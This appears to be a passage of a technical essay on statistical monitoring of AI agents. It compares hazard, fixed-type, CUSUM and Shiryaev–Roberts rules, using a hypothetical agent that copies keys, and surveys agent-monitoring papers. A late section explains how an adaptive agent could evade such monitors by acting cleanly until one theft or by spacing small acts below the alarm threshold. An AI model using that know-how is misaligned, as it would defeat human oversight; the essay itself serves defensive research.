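For the trusted agent, the floor is about 0.00009. Adding the hazard for step 101 raises the odds to 1:10,000, and the grave act multiplies them by 2,000, to 1:5, or a probability of 17%. Leaving out the chance that the agent turned at step 101 would give 15%. For the unproven agent, the odds rise from 1:200 to 10:1, or a probability of 91%.

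The hazard and fixed-type rules give different results because the hazard rule allows the risk to arise late in the run. The hazard rule also assumes more total risk, since a hazard of 0.00001 per step over 200 steps adds 0.2 percentage points to the trusted agent's 0.1% prior. That doesn't explain the gap, because the fixed-type rule with a 0.3% prior would still give only 0.02%.

Adding the hazard can still be a mistake if the 0.1% came from a record of complete episodes, because that record already includes agents that turned bad partway through, and the hazard would count them twice. If the operator instead puts the entire 0.1% into the hazard, at 0.000005 per step, and assumes that no agent starts out bad, the trusted agent's figure after the grave act is 9%. That is lower than 17% but still far above the threshold.

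The hazard can also vary from step to step. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) notes that a constant hazard corresponds to a geometric prior on the time of the change, and that other priors allow more variation. An agent's risk of being hijacked probably jumps whenever it reads text from an outsider. If the trusted agent opened an unfamiliar web page at step 98, and the monitor raised the hazard for that step to 0.001, the monitor's suspicion after the grave act would be 62% instead of 17%.

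### The same act at step 21

Suppose the agent copies the keys at step 21, after only 20 clean steps:

| Rule | Trusted | Unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 71% | 71% |
| Clock average | 11% | 15% |
| Fixed type | 20% | 93% |
| Hazard | 30% | 96% |

Twenty clean steps reduce the odds by a factor of only 8, so the act now outweighs them under every rule. The clock average now errs in the opposite direction, giving the live evidence too little weight. The live probability is 99.6%, but it has only about a tenth of the weight at step 21, so even a live probability of 100% would leave the trusted agent's figure at about 11%.

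If the score decayed by the second, it would also depend on how quickly the agent acted. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) replayed 20 recorded runs of coding agents with different gaps between actions. The monitor raised a score when things went wrong and let it decay with a half-life of 150 seconds. With gaps of a second or less, the score in every run stayed above the alarm threshold once it had crossed it. With gaps of 150 seconds or more, it never reached the threshold. The agents' actions were the same in each replay, so a change of server or a slower test suite could switch such a monitor from constant alarm to no alarm.

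Modgil also ran a monitor that updated once per action. The gaps had no effect on it, but it fired 26 times in a typical run of a few dozen actions. Updating once per action fixes the dependence on speed, but it doesn't make the alarms informative.

### Where trust enters in a long run

The hazard rule uses trust in two places, the starting prior and the hazard. Mixing the two agents' values shows which one matters. The table gives the chance that the agent is bad just after the grave act:

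| Starting prior | Hazard per step | Act at step 21 | Act at step 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 30% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 90% | 91% |
| 5% | 0.00001 | 93% | 17% |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 96% | 91% |

At step 21, a high prior or a high hazard alone raises the estimate to about 90% or more. By step 101, the prior makes no visible difference because the evidence from 100 clean steps has outweighed it. An operator of long-running agents should therefore use the trust record mainly to estimate how often agents turn bad during a run.

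The operator estimates the starting prior and the hazard from different parts of the record. A safety evaluation of the model is evidence about whether the agent starts out bad. To estimate the hazard, the operator needs to know how often good agents went wrong partway through, and under what conditions. A thousand clean runs on internal documents would justify a low starting prior, but they would provide little evidence about the hazard on a task that involves reading strangers' emails.

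### Two mild alarms with one cause

In a milder version of the episode, the agent opens a configuration file outside its project at step 101 instead of committing the theft. One detector flags the command and another flags the resulting entry in the system log, and each flag alone has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the second flag always accompanies the first, the pair also has a likelihood ratio of 20, but a monitor that treats the flags as independent will use 400.

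Under the hazard rule, double counting raises the trusted agent's figure from the correct 0.2% to 4%, and the unproven agent's from 9% to 67%. The trusted agent then crosses the 1% alarm threshold when it should not, and the unproven agent gets a much more drastic response than the evidence supports.

None of the four rules can detect this error. It doesn't change the result under the fixed-type rule, because the trusted agent's figure is far below the threshold with either ratio. For the same reason, that rule would also fail to flag the theft of the keys. The monitor has to correct for the overlap before applying any rule.

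### Wald, Page and Shiryaev

Statisticians developed versions of these rules decades ago, mostly for factory inspection. The rules give different answers because each is optimal for a different goal.

The fixed-type rule is close to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test multiplies likelihood ratios until the product crosses an upper or lower boundary, and the boundary crossed determines which hypothesis is accepted. *AgentAssay* (2026), which uses the test to check AI agents' pass rates, reports that it needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same limits on both kinds of error, whichever hypothesis is true.

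A sequential test can need about half as many trials as a test with a fixed sample size. In an example from *AgentAssay*, a developer wants to know whether an agent still passes 90% of its tests or has dropped to 80%, with error rates of 5% and 10%. The fixed-size test needs about 109 trials. By Wald's standard approximation, the sequential test would need about 54 on average, whichever pass rate is true.

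Wald's test can stop early, which helps when deciding whether to release an agent but is a disadvantage when monitoring one already at work. With both error rates set at 1%, the test would end once the product passed 99 or fell below 1/99. In the coding episode, it would end after 44 clean steps with the verdict that the agent is good, and monitoring would stop 57 steps before the theft.

E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, published in 1954, is designed for a process that may change at any time. It adds up log likelihood ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so an agent can't build up credit from clean steps. The theft gives the same total at step 21 as at step 101, corresponding to a likelihood ratio of 2,000. According to Halme and Koivunen, among all rules with at least a given average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average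 detection delay.

CUSUM has no prior, so trust can affect only its alarm threshold. A threshold equivalent to a ratio of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 steps, or five full episodes, between false alarms, and the theft would cross it. Guaranteeing an average of at least 100 episodes would require a threshold of 20,000, which the theft alone would not cross. The real average may be much longer than the guarantee, and an operator can measure it by running the monitor on clean episodes.

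Albert Shiryaev analysed the hazard rule in the 1960s. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of later work in the field, describes the goal as minimising a penalty of 1 for a false alarm plus a smaller penalty, c, for each observation after the change. If the hazard is constant, the best procedure is to raise an alarm when the probability that a change has occurred passes a threshold. Equivalently, the rule minimises the average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

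The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is a related method that doesn't need a known hazard. Its score starts at zero, and at each step the procedure adds 1 to the score and multiplies the result by the step's likelihood ratio. In the example, the score settles at 9 during the clean steps and jumps to 20,000 after the theft. Multiplying 20,000 by each agent's hazard gives odds of 0.2 for the trusted agent and 10 for the unproven one, the same odds as under the hazard rule.

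The monitor can therefore compute the score the same way for every agent and adjust only the alarm threshold for trust. To act at odds of 1 to 100, it should raise an alarm at a score of about 1,000 for the trusted agent and 20 for the unproven one. Since the score is 10 just before each new observation, any step with a ratio above 2 would set off the alarm for the unproven agent. An alarm that sensitive is reasonable for prompting a quick second look, but far too sensitive for triggering a shutdown.

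Halme and Koivunen compared the methods in a simulation, with thresholds set so that each gave a false alarm once every 1,000 observations on average. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, which occurs when the change comes at the start. The Shiryaev and Shiryaev–Roberts methods detected later changes faster. This favours those two methods for detecting hijacking, which can happen at any point in a run, but CUSUM is safer if the operator has no idea when trouble is likely.

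### Results with AI agents

Researchers have started to apply these tests to AI agents, though mostly to catch failed tasks rather than misbehaviour. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores that a verifier, a separate AI model, gives to each step of an agent's work. It estimates how much more likely the sequence of scores so far is in a failing run than in a successful one, and stops the run when this ratio crosses a threshold. It sets the threshold from past successful runs to keep false alarms within a chosen limit.

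On one question-answering dataset, with a limit of 40% on false alarms, the results were:

| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 78% | 31% | 2.5 |
| Verifier's raw scores | 84% | 60% | 1.4 |
| Verifier's scores, threshold set from past runs | 36% | 12% | 3.0 |

The sequential test caught more than twice as many failures as the other method that kept to the limit, but its flags were not stronger evidence. A ratio of 2.5 would barely change a 0.1% prior. The test is useful here because failure is common and a false alarm only wastes computation. On a set of mathematics problems, it let the agent keep 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes). The verifier-based alternatives needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

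A simpler method may do nearly as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the sequential test with a single threshold on the latest score, also calibrated on past runs. On mathematics problems, the sequential test caught somewhat more wrong solutions, but the single threshold raised alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the sequential test faster, but the two papers used different models and measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged each method's delay only over the failures it caught, which can make a method look fast if it misses the difficult cases.

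Signal quality mattered more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's scores with the model's own confidence in its words, detection fell from over 90% to around 50% at a similar false-alarm rate, and all the monitors they tested lost detection power.

Corll (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Amplify, Don't Create*, which tests CUSUM on attacks that spread hostile instructions thinly over a long run. For one type of task, the detector scored hostile steps slightly higher than harmless ones, and adding up the scores helped separate attacks from harmless runs. For a broader set of tasks, the detector scored hostile and harmless steps alike, and no CUSUM setting helped.

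That experiment had only four usable attacks of the first type and three of the second, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how well the mechanism works in general. Corll also warns against counting four models' runs on the same three tasks as 12 independent tests.

The same tools can help with audits. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) combines Wald's likelihood ratios with Shiryaev–Roberts sums, so an auditor can check the results after every test and stop at any time without exceeding the promised false-alarm rate. An ordinary significance test loses this guarantee if the auditor keeps checking the results and stops when they seem convincing.

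### Where the likelihood ratios come from

The example assumed ratios of 0.9 and 2,000, and a real operator would struggle to measure either. Suppose bad agents copy keys in one step out of 50. For the ratio to be 2,000, good agents must do it in one step out of 100,000. By the rule of three, the operator would need to observe about 300,000 steps by good agents, or 1,500 full episodes, without a single case to establish with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than that. The operator would also need enough episodes with bad agents to estimate their rate.

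The ratio for a clean step looks harmless because it is so close to 1, but an error in it compounds at every step. For the trusted agent, after the grave act at step 101:

| Ratio for each clean step | Fixed-type rule | Hazard rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 80% |

Changing the ratio from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by almost 14,000 under the fixed-type rule and by 10 under the hazard rule. This is a practical reason to use a hazard rate even if the operator is unsure of its value. The odds are roughly proportional to the hazard, so setting it three times too high makes them about three times too high, however long the run.

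Single steps may also carry too little information. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied runs in which every command used legitimate tools but the agent had drifted from its authorised task. They tried nine measures of individual steps with three models. The best combination had an AUC of 73%, where guessing gives 50%, and one measure was close to 50% with all three models.

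When a model instead judged whether the agent had kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence, the AUC on the same runs rose to between 97% and 99%. The model judged the runs after they had ended, which is easier than spotting drift as it happens. Still, the difference suggests a monitor should not rate each step in isolation and multiply the results. The correct ratio for a step depends on what came before it. For example, opening a payroll database is alarming if the agent was asked to fix a website's fonts, but ordinary if it was asked to work on payroll.

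Sadhuka and colleagues estimate a single likelihood ratio for the whole run so far, instead of multiplying the ratios from each step. They train a simple statistical model to predict failure from all the scores up to a given step, convert its prediction to odds, and divide by the odds of failure in the training data to get this ratio. They found that a few hundred labelled runs were enough.

That works for failed tasks, which are plentiful. Even then, estimation errors caused one version of the method to exceed the false-alarm limit on two of the three datasets in the main comparison, because its theoretical threshold is guaranteed to work only with exact ratios. Setting the threshold from past successful runs solved the problem, since the limit then holds even if the ratios are wrong. An operator looking for rare misbehaviour can do this too, because it requires only good episodes, but it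 doesn't show how many bad agents the monitor would miss.

### An agent that adapts to the rule

Using a ratio of 0.9 also assumes that a bad agent is a little careless at every step. An agent that knows how the monitor works can behave perfectly until it steals the keys, so the true ratio for its clean steps is 1. Under the fixed-type rule, 72 clean steps beforehand would still count enough in its favor to offset the evidence from the theft.

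The hazard rule limits that credit, but an agent can still exploit it by keeping its acts small and spacing them out. Suppose the trusted agent commits three acts with a ratio of 50 each, separated by 60 clean steps. If the monitor keeps using a ratio of 0.9 for clean steps, its suspicion peaks at about 0.5% each time and never crosses the 1% threshold. With the correct ratio of 1, the three acts would have a combined ratio of 125,000, enough to raise a 0.1% prior to 99%.

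Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no test can solve this problem if monitoring ends once the agent passes. The evaluator can't detect an adversary that behaves exactly like a good agent until then. The expected number of extra violations afterwards grows in proportion to the number of unwatched tasks. A stricter test doesn't help if good agents still pass it as often and then work unwatched for as long.

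Continued monitoring did help, even against an adversary that knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. In simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, Singh counted an average of 12 violations without monitoring. The average fell to 3.8 with a likelihood-ratio monitor that weighed the evidence for many possible rates of misbehaviour at once and permanently stopped the agent at the first alarm. A version that tested for a single rate allowed 4.7. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without attacks.

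Much of the improvement came from ending the work early. The better monitor stopped 45 of 48 deployments, and the average number of tasks carried out fell from 24 to about 12. Violations per task fell less sharply, from 0.50 to 0.31.

Stopping at the first alarm also prevents the agent from regaining trust through later good behaviour. If the coding agent completes its last 99 steps without another suspicious act, the hazard rule lowers the estimate for the trusted agent from 17% to 0.01%, and for the unproven agent from 91% to 0.5%. But an agent that already has the keys may have no reason to do anything else wrong, so its later clean steps are not evidence that the copying was innocent. The monitor should save its estimate at the time of the act and lower it only for evidence about the act itself, such as confirmation from the operator that the transfer was authorised.
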